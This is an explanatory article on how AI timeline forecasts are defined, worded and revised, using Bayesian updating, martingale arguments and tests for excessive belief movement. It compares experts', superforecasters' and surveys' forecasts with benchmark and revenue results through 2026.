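# How AI experts revise timeline forecasts after surprising results, and whether they herd

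## What an AI timeline forecast is and who makes one

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to reach a defined level of ability by a given date. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company executives and hobbyists publish them, and officials and investors consult them when deciding how soon to prepare. Since about 2020, most published dates have moved earlier, some by decades. In 2020, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, gave "general AI" an even chance of arriving by about 2070. By early 2026, that date had moved to about 2033, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

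When many forecasters move the same way at once, they may be responding to the same public results. They may also be herding, which means stating forecasts closer to everyone else's than their own information warrants. Telling the two apart requires first knowing what each person forecast and which question they were answering.

### Reading a forecast

A full forecast gives the probability that an event will have happened by each future date. Its graph starts near zero and never falls, because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. The points below are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Adamczewski (2024) read the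 20% and 80% points off the same curve in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Year | Probability that HLMI is feasible by then |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2031 | 20% |
| 2047 | 50% |
| 2110 | 80% |

The median date is 2047, the year beside 50%. The probability by 2030 lies between the rows for 2027 and 2031, and a straight line between them gives roughly 17 or 18%. The curve is also lopsided, rising from 20% to 50% in sixteen years and then taking another sixty-three to reach 80%. A forecaster who felt sure that HLMI would arrive between 2045 and 2050 could have the same median date while giving it no chance of arriving by 2030. This is why Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of the median alone.

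This curve is an average across respondents, each of whom gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs, then averaged the probabilities year by year. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and often misses one of the three points, but Adamczewski tried curves that hit all three and found that the average hardly changed. Respondents disagreed widely, which the average doesn't show. Among those who gave a probability for HLMI within twenty years, the middle 70% ranged from 4% to 75%.

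### What the forecasts are about

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both questions, they told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which is a natural reading of the phrase but not the definition respondents were given.

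Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Sarma and colleagues collect definitions ranging from systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level, through systems that can automate AI research, to "transformative" AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when its effects on society become measurable. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

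The figures that forecasters quote most depend on two definitions. One comes from a Metaculus question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces on a rival forecasting site. It concerns a single system that passes several tests. In one test, judges try to expose the system as a machine during a two-hour conversation that can include images and audio. Another tests general robotic skill. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, finds this definition both too strict and too loose, because a system able to do most remote office work might fail the robotics test, while one that passed every test might still be unable to carry out long projects.

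The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts, excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The panel's widely quoted median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%). The experts' conditional figure for 2065 is 75%, or 60% overall, which puts the date with an even chance somewhere in the late 2050s. This arithmetic is rough because it combines medians of separate answers, but it moves the date later by most of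 a decade.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supplies a different kind of quantity, the time horizon. It measures existing systems and is not itself a date. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled people on most of them and ran AI models on the same set. For each model they fitted the equation

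p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

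METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that horizons are measured on self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and that the human times come from people new to the project. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person two hours. For work that depends on looking at a screen, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The estimates also become less precise as models become too capable for the test. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Forecasters still watch the measure because it yields new numbers every few months, whereas nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of HLMI.

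### How wording moves the answer

In the 2023 respondents' combined forecasts, HLMI has an even chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation of labour has an even chance by 2116, 69 years later. The two dates ought to be close, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too.

AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it assigns questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking two different kinds of researcher. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

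They do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in the surrounding questions. Only the HLMI respondents read an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The full-automation respondents first had to estimate when four particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Starting from the hardest case may well push the final date later, but everyone in that group went through the same sequence, so the data cannot show whether it did. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents pictured humans keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or that they had not thought very carefully.

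A researcher who answers 2047 to the HLMI question and one who answers 2116 to the full-automation question may hold the same view of AI. Readers seldom learn this, because writers mostly report only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles citing the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Adamczewski also pooled the two sets of answers with equal weight and, using the median respondent instead of the mean, got 2073.

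The wording of the question also affects the answers. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing (the fixed-probabilities wording). The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years wording). Someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to both. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw answers, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years under the fixed-probabilities wording. Under the fixed-years wording, the median chance was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years.

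After fitting their curves, Grace and colleagues put the two waits at 17 and 34 years. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the survey's headline date between 2022 and 2023. Many respondents probably have no settled curve and work one out when they receive a questionnaire. If so, some of the apparent disagreement among experts comes from instability in each expert's own answers.

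### Who makes the forecasts

Published AI researchers are the largest group of forecasters and have the least practice at forecasting AI timelines. In 2023, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals to take a survey, and 15% took part. They know the technology, but only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive.

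Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record on near-term questions, mostly about world politics. Most earned the title in forecasting tournaments, and others through the public website Good Judgment Open, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Superforecasters' accuracy has held up over several years of geopolitical questions, but it is much less clear whether it carries over to an unprecedented technology decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the same questions to superforecasters and to experts (AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers). In spring 2026 the superforecasters' conditional median date for AGI was 2047, close to the experts' 2050.

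Metaculus users are self-selected, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those drawn to the site's AI questions are unusually interested in AI. Most commentators cite the question Anthony (2020) opened, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that this would happen by June 2033, a 25% chance that it would happen before October 2028, and a 25% chance that it would happen after June 2045.

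The leaders of AI companies give the earliest dates. According to 80,000 Hours, their timelines in January 2025 were two to five years. They see models before the public does, but they also need to raise money. 80,000 Hours says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic over the longer run.

Finally, perhaps a few dozen people publish detailed timeline models, which derive a date from explicit assumptions about factors like computing power and the speed of research. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated when developers could afford computation on a scale set by the human brain, and gave a median of around 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback from AI speeding up AI research. This group overlaps with the others, so two groups that agree may contain some of the same people. Eli Lifland, for instance, is a leader of Samotsvety, a team of highly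 rated forecasters, and also worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress.

### Why a group's date moves

A group's median date can move because its members changed their minds, because different people answered, or because the question changed. Only a change of mind counts as a revision when judging how people respond to evidence.

A group's average forecast can change because different people answered, even if nobody revised their forecast. Suppose half of a group expects AGI in 2035 and half in 2060, so that the average is between 2047 and 2048. If three quarters of the next year's respondents expect 2035 and the rest still expect 2060, the average drops to 2041. This can happen on Metaculus whenever newcomers join a question, and in the surveys of AI researchers, which drew on two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents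 who had published at the two original conferences (58% of the total) held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the new venues probably don't explain the earlier dates in that survey. But comparing the two groups' answers still doesn't show how many individuals revised their forecasts, or by how much. Measuring that requires a matched panel, in which the same people answer the question again and each answer is compared with that person's previous one. The Forecasting Research Institute has such a panel, made up of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026.

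Changes to the question are sometimes obvious, as when another team repeated the researcher survey in 2019 and reworded the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the resulting data as not directly comparable. Other changes are easy to miss. For example, "within ten years" meant by 2032 to a respondent in 2022 and by 2033 to one in 2023.

METR's test has changed too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who forecast the time horizon for the end of 2026 may have had a different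 test in mind from the current one.

All three kinds of change can occur between forecasts that use the same label. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for "HLMI", seventeen years earlier than the 2023 survey. But there the letters stand for human-level machine intelligence, the definition covers only cognitive tasks, and the respondents had volunteered to predict AI progress in 2025. The two medians alone can't show how much of the seventeen-year difference comes from people changing their minds.

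## How a forecast should move when evidence arrives

When one person answers the same question twice, probability theory limits how the second answer can differ from the first. Forecasters choose their starting probability, but the size of each revision depends on how likely the new result was under each possibility they had considered.

### Bayes' rule with two hypotheses

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to "fast progress" in AI over the next decade and a 60% chance to "slow progress". A company is about to run its new model on a very hard test. The forecaster thinks the model has a 30% chance of passing if progress is fast and a 10% chance if progress is slow. Multiplying these numbers gives the chance of each combination:

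| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Slow progress | 6% | 54% | 60% |
| Total | 18% | 82% | 100% |

If the model passes, only the "passes" column applies. Fast progress accounts for 12 of the 18 points in that column, so its probability rises to 67%. If the model fails, fast progress accounts for 28 of the 82 points in the "fails" column, so its probability drops to 34%. This calculation is Bayes' rule, and a forecaster who follows it is a Bayesian.

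Odds give the same answer more quickly. The odds of fast progress start at 2 to 3. A pass is three times as likely under fast progress as under slow, so the odds triple to 6 to 3, or 67%. Only the ratio between the two chances affects how far the forecast should move. If the chances of a pass had been 3% and 1%, a pass would have been far more surprising, but the forecaster should still have moved to 67%. A pass would also have been very surprising if both chances had been 1%, but it should not have changed the forecast at all. A surprising result therefore justifies a new timeline forecast only if it is more likely on some timelines than on others.

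Suppose the forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Their overall forecast is then 30% before the test, 43% after a pass and 27% after a fail.

### Which revisions a forecaster can foresee

Before the test, the forecaster can calculate the average probability of fast progress after it as 18% × 67% + 82% × 34% = 40%, the same as the current probability. The average after a test equals the probability before it for any test and any set of hypotheses. If the average had been 50%, the forecaster would already have had reason to say 50%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

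The rule allows forecasters to know which way their probability will probably move. The forecaster above has an 82% chance of moving down by 6 points, balanced by a smaller chance of moving up by 27. People often state the rule too strongly and say that the direction should be unpredictable. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on how language models revise their beliefs, gives the correct formula but then infers that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update from the prior belief alone. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which charts forecasters' timelines moving later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, repeats the claim about direction.

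Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives a starker example in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election has a 99% chance of becoming more confident when they open the newspaper. The 1% chance of dropping to zero keeps their expected confidence at 99%.

Predictable moves can also continue for years. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive by 2040 unless progress stalls, and sees a 10% chance of a permanent stall in each of the next six years. The probability of AGI by 2040 starts at 0.9⁶, or 53%. Each year without a stall raises it, to 59%, 66%, 73%, 81%, 90% and finally 100%. This forecaster therefore has a 53% chance of correctly revising upward six years in a row.

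Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, extend the rule from single probabilities to whole forecast curves. They prove that if a forecaster's successive curves for one event are calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the forecasts so far imply, then the expected change at every point on the curve is zero. So the probability of AGI by 2030, 2040 or any other fixed date should not change on average, and neither should the mean arrival date. The result does not cover the median date, which is not an average.

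### Why median dates drift

Forecasters usually publish their median date, which can move later even when their estimate of the yearly chance stays the same. A forecaster might think AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. The chance of twenty years passing without AGI is then 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so at the start of 2027 the median date is 2047. If 2027 passes without AGI, the yearly chance is still 3.4%, so the median is again twenty years away, in 2048.

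The forecaster could have predicted that shift with almost 97% confidence. An uneventful year also lowers the probability of AGI before 2047 from 50% to 48%, but the 3.4% chance of a jump to 100% balances the fall. The median, however, moves later by roughly a third of a year on average, because an uneventful year moves it one year later and an arrival moves it only about 19.5 years earlier (0.966 × 1 − 0.034 × 19.5). The mean date starts about 29 years away, so an arrival moves it earlier by a larger amount, just enough to cancel the drift.

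A forecaster who always says "twenty years away" may therefore be consistent. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* finds it suspicious that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said something like AGI was two to three years away and said the same about twenty months later. Suppose Amodei meant a median of two and a half years and assumed the same chance of AGI arriving each month. Twenty months without AGI would then have had a 63% probability, so repeating the forecast would not suggest an error.

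The same commenter says Elon Musk has put fully autonomous driving about one year away in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. If one year was the median each time, the chance of ten failures in a row was about one in a thousand. A forecaster can defend repeating the same wait by assuming a constant chance of arrival each year, but that defence becomes implausible once the stated wait has passed a few times over. For a forecast of "twenty years away", that takes most of a lifetime.

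The defence also assumes that the forecaster learned nothing during the year except that AGI had not arrived. Someone who is sure that AGI will come between 2045 and 2050 has no reason to move the date after an uneventful 2027. The combined HLMI curve from the 2023 researcher survey, with 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, lies between these cases. If 2027 ends without HLMI and nobody has learned anything else, the new median is the date at which the old curve reached 55% (the 10% now ruled out, plus half of the remaining 90%), which is between 2050 and 2057. Waiting alone pushes such dates later. Forecasters who have moved theirs earlier since 2020 either had evidence strong enough to outweigh this effect or moved for some other reason.

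### Testing for too much movement

Forecasters can also change their minds too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a way to check for this without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in the forecaster's probability, p. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a Bayesian who starts from the right probability, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty over any period.

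The proof is short. For a single revision from p to q, movement minus reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Before the evidence arrives, only q is unknown. Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero. In the fast-and-slow example, expected movement and expected reduction are both 0.0156.

Suppose a forecaster's probability for some event goes from 0.40 to 0.25, then to 0.50, then to 0.35. The changes are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.15, so the movement is 0.0225 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.1075. Uncertainty has fallen from 0.24 to 0.2275, a reduction of 0.0125. The movement is more than eight times the reduction in uncertainty.

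This is only weak evidence that the forecaster made a mistake. The two quantities are equal only on average, across all the ways the evidence could have turned out, and a forecaster sometimes does get strong evidence for one side and then for the other. The question is also still open. A Bayesian starting at 0.40 should expect total movement of 0.24 by the time the answer is known, and this forecaster's movement so far is 0.1075, less than half of that. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a Bayesian with the same start has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a total movement of about 2.64. They think the true cutoffs are lower (for a start at 50%, nearer 1.31 than the 2.69 their formula gives), but 0.1075 is far below even 1.31.

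Too little movement in a single stream of forecasts does not prove that the forecaster made a mistake. The forecaster who was waiting for a stall updated correctly, but ended up certain after total movement of less than 0.04, while uncertainty fell by 0.25.

The test becomes useful when it pools many streams. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take 28 streams like the one above. The streams should also be largely independent, which forecasts from 28 people reacting to the same model releases would not be. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to other researchers' data on 3,408 volunteers, who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% higher than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too, so part of the excess seems to be a personal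 habit.

A pooled figure can hide errors that cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people revise their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An AI forecaster with both habits would overreact to small benchmark gains and underreact to a real breakthrough, but could still pass the test.

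Applying the test to AI timelines raises two further problems. It counts random variation in someone's answers as movement, and the researcher surveys suggest there is a lot of it. It also needs probabilities, whereas most published revisions are dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be likely for some Bayesian. For example, a forecaster who gives a small chance to AGI taking thousands of years could rationally move their mean date by decades after modest news. So nobody can tell whether a shift from 2031 to 2033 and back to 2030 is excessive without knowing how widely the forecaster's probabilities were spread.

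### Carlsmith on predictable worry

Carlsmith's essay is about the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, but its argument applies to any probability, including a timeline forecast. Carlsmith noticed in 2023 that when a company released a better model, many people who tried it became more worried. That reaction makes sense for people who had not expected AI to improve so fast, but those who had expected it should have been worried already.

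Carlsmith imagines someone who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". This person will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%. But they may well say 10%, because the model still feels abstract.

Nobody should give more than a 1-in-x chance to their own probability ever becoming x times as large. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so if someone at 10% had more than a one-in-five chance of reaching 50%, the average of their future probabilities would exceed 10%. The person in the example has an 80% chance of reaching 50%, which is four times the limit.

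The same check works for timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and would move to 40% on seeing an AI agent complete a month-long project alone. The forecaster can then put the chance of seeing such an agent at no more than 25%. If the forecaster thinks it is more likely than that, either the 10% is too low or the planned reaction is too strong.

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe once the systems exist. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened when facing such a machine than an 8% chance would suggest, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

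This reasoning depends on trusting the later reaction. Carlsmith points out that people with a fear of flying know their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once they board, but they should not raise it in advance. For AI, Carlsmith mostly trusts the later estimate, because it will be based on more evidence. That is a judgement, and a forecaster who thinks people get carried away by impressive demonstrations could reasonably trust the earlier estimate instead.

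Some increases in worry are both predictable and correct. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise by two points, to 10%. A passenger who jumps to 50% must have learned something else or started with the wrong number.

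Carlsmith thinks someone who said 0.1% last year and now has good reason to say 10% should say 10% rather than keep the old number for consistency, even though last year's figure implied at most a 1% chance of such a change. The earlier number may not have been based on a full set of hypotheses. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, treats learning within a model and replacing the model as separate steps. The decision-maker in Ba's theory applies Bayes' rule within one model and switches only when a rival explains the data better by some set factor. If that factor is 20, and each new result is three times as likely under the rival, the decision-maker keeps the old model after two results (a factor of 9) and switches after the third (27). To an observer, the decision-maker would seem stubborn for a long time and then suddenly change their mind.

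### Bad luck and correlated evidence

A forecaster who has moved a date earlier five times in a row can reply that the evidence happened to point that way each time. The example of the forecaster waiting for a stall shows that this can be true, and Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) show in *Learning About the Long Run* that it can stay true for decades.

In one simulation, forecasters follow Bayes' rule but have to learn how the economy works as they go. They start in 1951 with beliefs that lean towards stable interest rates, based on the long US history on the gold standard. US rates then rose for decades and fell for decades. Receiving the data as it came in, the simulated forecasters made the same kinds of error as real professionals. They missed repeatedly in the same direction, and their revisions predicted their later mistakes.

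In further simulations, Farmer and colleagues set the true process themselves. Forecasters who began by assuming that changes in interest rates fade faster than they really do under-reacted to news, and those who began by assuming that they fade more slowly over-reacted. Even after seventy years, the forecasters' estimates were far from the truth. Farmer and colleagues also cite the economist Anna Cieslak's point that a pattern in past errors can be obvious afterwards even if it was very hard to detect at the time.

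Forecasters who repeatedly move their AI dates earlier may therefore be using the evidence well, but from a bad starting point. Learning was slow in these simulations because quarterly changes in interest rates provide little information about the long run. Farmer and colleagues expect much faster learning where a pattern repeats often, so a bad starting point is a weaker explanation for forecasts of METR's time horizon than for forecasts of HLMI.

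Forecasters should move less on a series of results when those results are correlated. Suppose the forecaster who gave fast progress a 40% probability sees three models in a row pass equally hard tests. If the results are independent once the speed of progress is known, each pass triples the odds of fast progress, and the probability rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. The steps shrink because each pass makes the next one less surprising. But if the three passes come from one model taking three very similar tests, the second and third add almost nothing, and the forecaster should stop near 67%. Going on to 95% would count the same evidence three times.

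An onlooker sees three upward revisions in both cases. The forecaster who counted the evidence three times should revise back down, but the onlooker could easily conclude that this forecaster was too slow and should have made the whole change at once.

Carlsmith's bound limits how large a change in a forecast luck can plausibly explain. If a forecaster moves from 10% to 50% for AGI by a fixed date, that change had at most a one-in-five chance according to the earlier forecast, so luck is a believable explanation. A move from 2% to 50% had at most a one-in-25 chance, so a mistaken starting point is the more likely explanation.

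The number of forecasters who changed their estimates adds little evidence that they made an error rather than had bad luck. If a hundred forecasters all went from 10% to 50% after the same few model releases, a single instance of bad luck could explain every change, because they all watched the same history of AI. To separate luck from error, we need either forecasts on many unrelated questions or a record of how likely those forecasters thought the releases were beforehand.

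## How far recent AI results have surprised forecasters

Many people who publish AI timelines have also forecast test scores, revenues and other figures a year or two ahead. Enough of those forecasts have now resolved to show how likely forecasters thought recent results were beforehand.

### Measuring a surprise

One way to measure a surprise is by the percentile at which the result falls in the forecaster's earlier distribution. A result at the 50th percentile matches the forecaster's median, while a result at the 97th means the forecaster gave only a 3% chance to anything higher. Over many unrelated questions, results should spread evenly across the percentiles of a well-calibrated forecaster's distributions, and about 80% should fall inside the 80% intervals. If most results land near the top, the forecasts have been too low.

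In a well-known early miss, forecasters underestimated AI progress on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. In 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a site where people forecast for prize money. The best AI system at the time solved about 7% of the problems, and forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, far into the upper tail of their distribution (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*).

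That score came from one new model, Minerva, whose results appeared on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the same forecast would have been too high. Scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) often jump like this, so a single question is a poor test of a forecaster. Hypermind's forecasters also predicted scores on three other benchmarks. Their forecasts were far too low on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, slightly low on video recognition, and too high on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering.

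Steinhardt then made personal forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The further 19-point rise on MATH did not surprise Steinhardt, who had already taken the 2022 jump into account.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions to close. On AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

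| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results showed faster progress than the experts had forecast, but only the Olympiad result was a large surprise to them. All four depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

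Some superforecasters may not have known the latest scores. Steinhardt found that in the tournament's first round, they gave a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva scored 50% at about the time they were answering.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat either a simple naive rule, which predicts that the latest value will persist, or a simple trend rule, which predicts that the latest change will continue. The institute thinks this is partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

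### The survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers about AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored the forecasts in January 2026. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

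| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
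| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasters were well calibrated overall on the five benchmarks, with about 81% of their 80% intervals containing the outcome. The share for OSWorld is probably a little high, because Epoch AI raised that benchmark's outcome from 66.3% after publication. Fewer than half of the respondents gave usable intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

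The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks, because its nearly perfect median combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. As Binksmith and colleagues point out, o3 had already passed the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. That median turned out to be about 30 points too low, while the median among people who answered after the announcement was about 10 points too high.

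Epoch AI's reviewer thinks the later respondents over-reacted to o3, and admits doing the same. But the 24% they started from was also misleading. It came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI, whose measurements determined the answer, later put o3 at about 19%.

Old figures also explain part of the misses on Cybench and revenue. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. The $4.7 billion revenue figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start. Revenue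 actually grew to about 4.8 times that level, so the forecast would still have been much too low.

These respondents were therefore about right on benchmarks, but their forecasts were much too low for revenue and too high for public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate a model as high-risk for helping people create biological, chemical or nuclear threats, and Epoch AI counts that as having happened.

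### Faster than expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts did worse than AI Digest's readers. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

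The test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The top four models before it had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. The jump from one model to the next therefore overstates the advance in what AI could do overall. The forecast was still far too low, because the median expert had expected AI to take five years to solve that many.

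A new result came close to the panel's time-horizon forecast even sooner. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was only 18 minutes below the forecast, so most of the growth expected over eight months had come within 18 days. The size of the surprise will depend on the final figure for 2026.

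Benjamin Todd, who wrote *The case for AGI by 2030* and sits on the panel, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026 and puts the actual score at the end of 2025 at 53%, compared with the institute's 33%.

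AI Digest's readers had expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the expert panel, expected less than that a year later. Whether experts underestimated AI therefore depends partly on which experts were asked.

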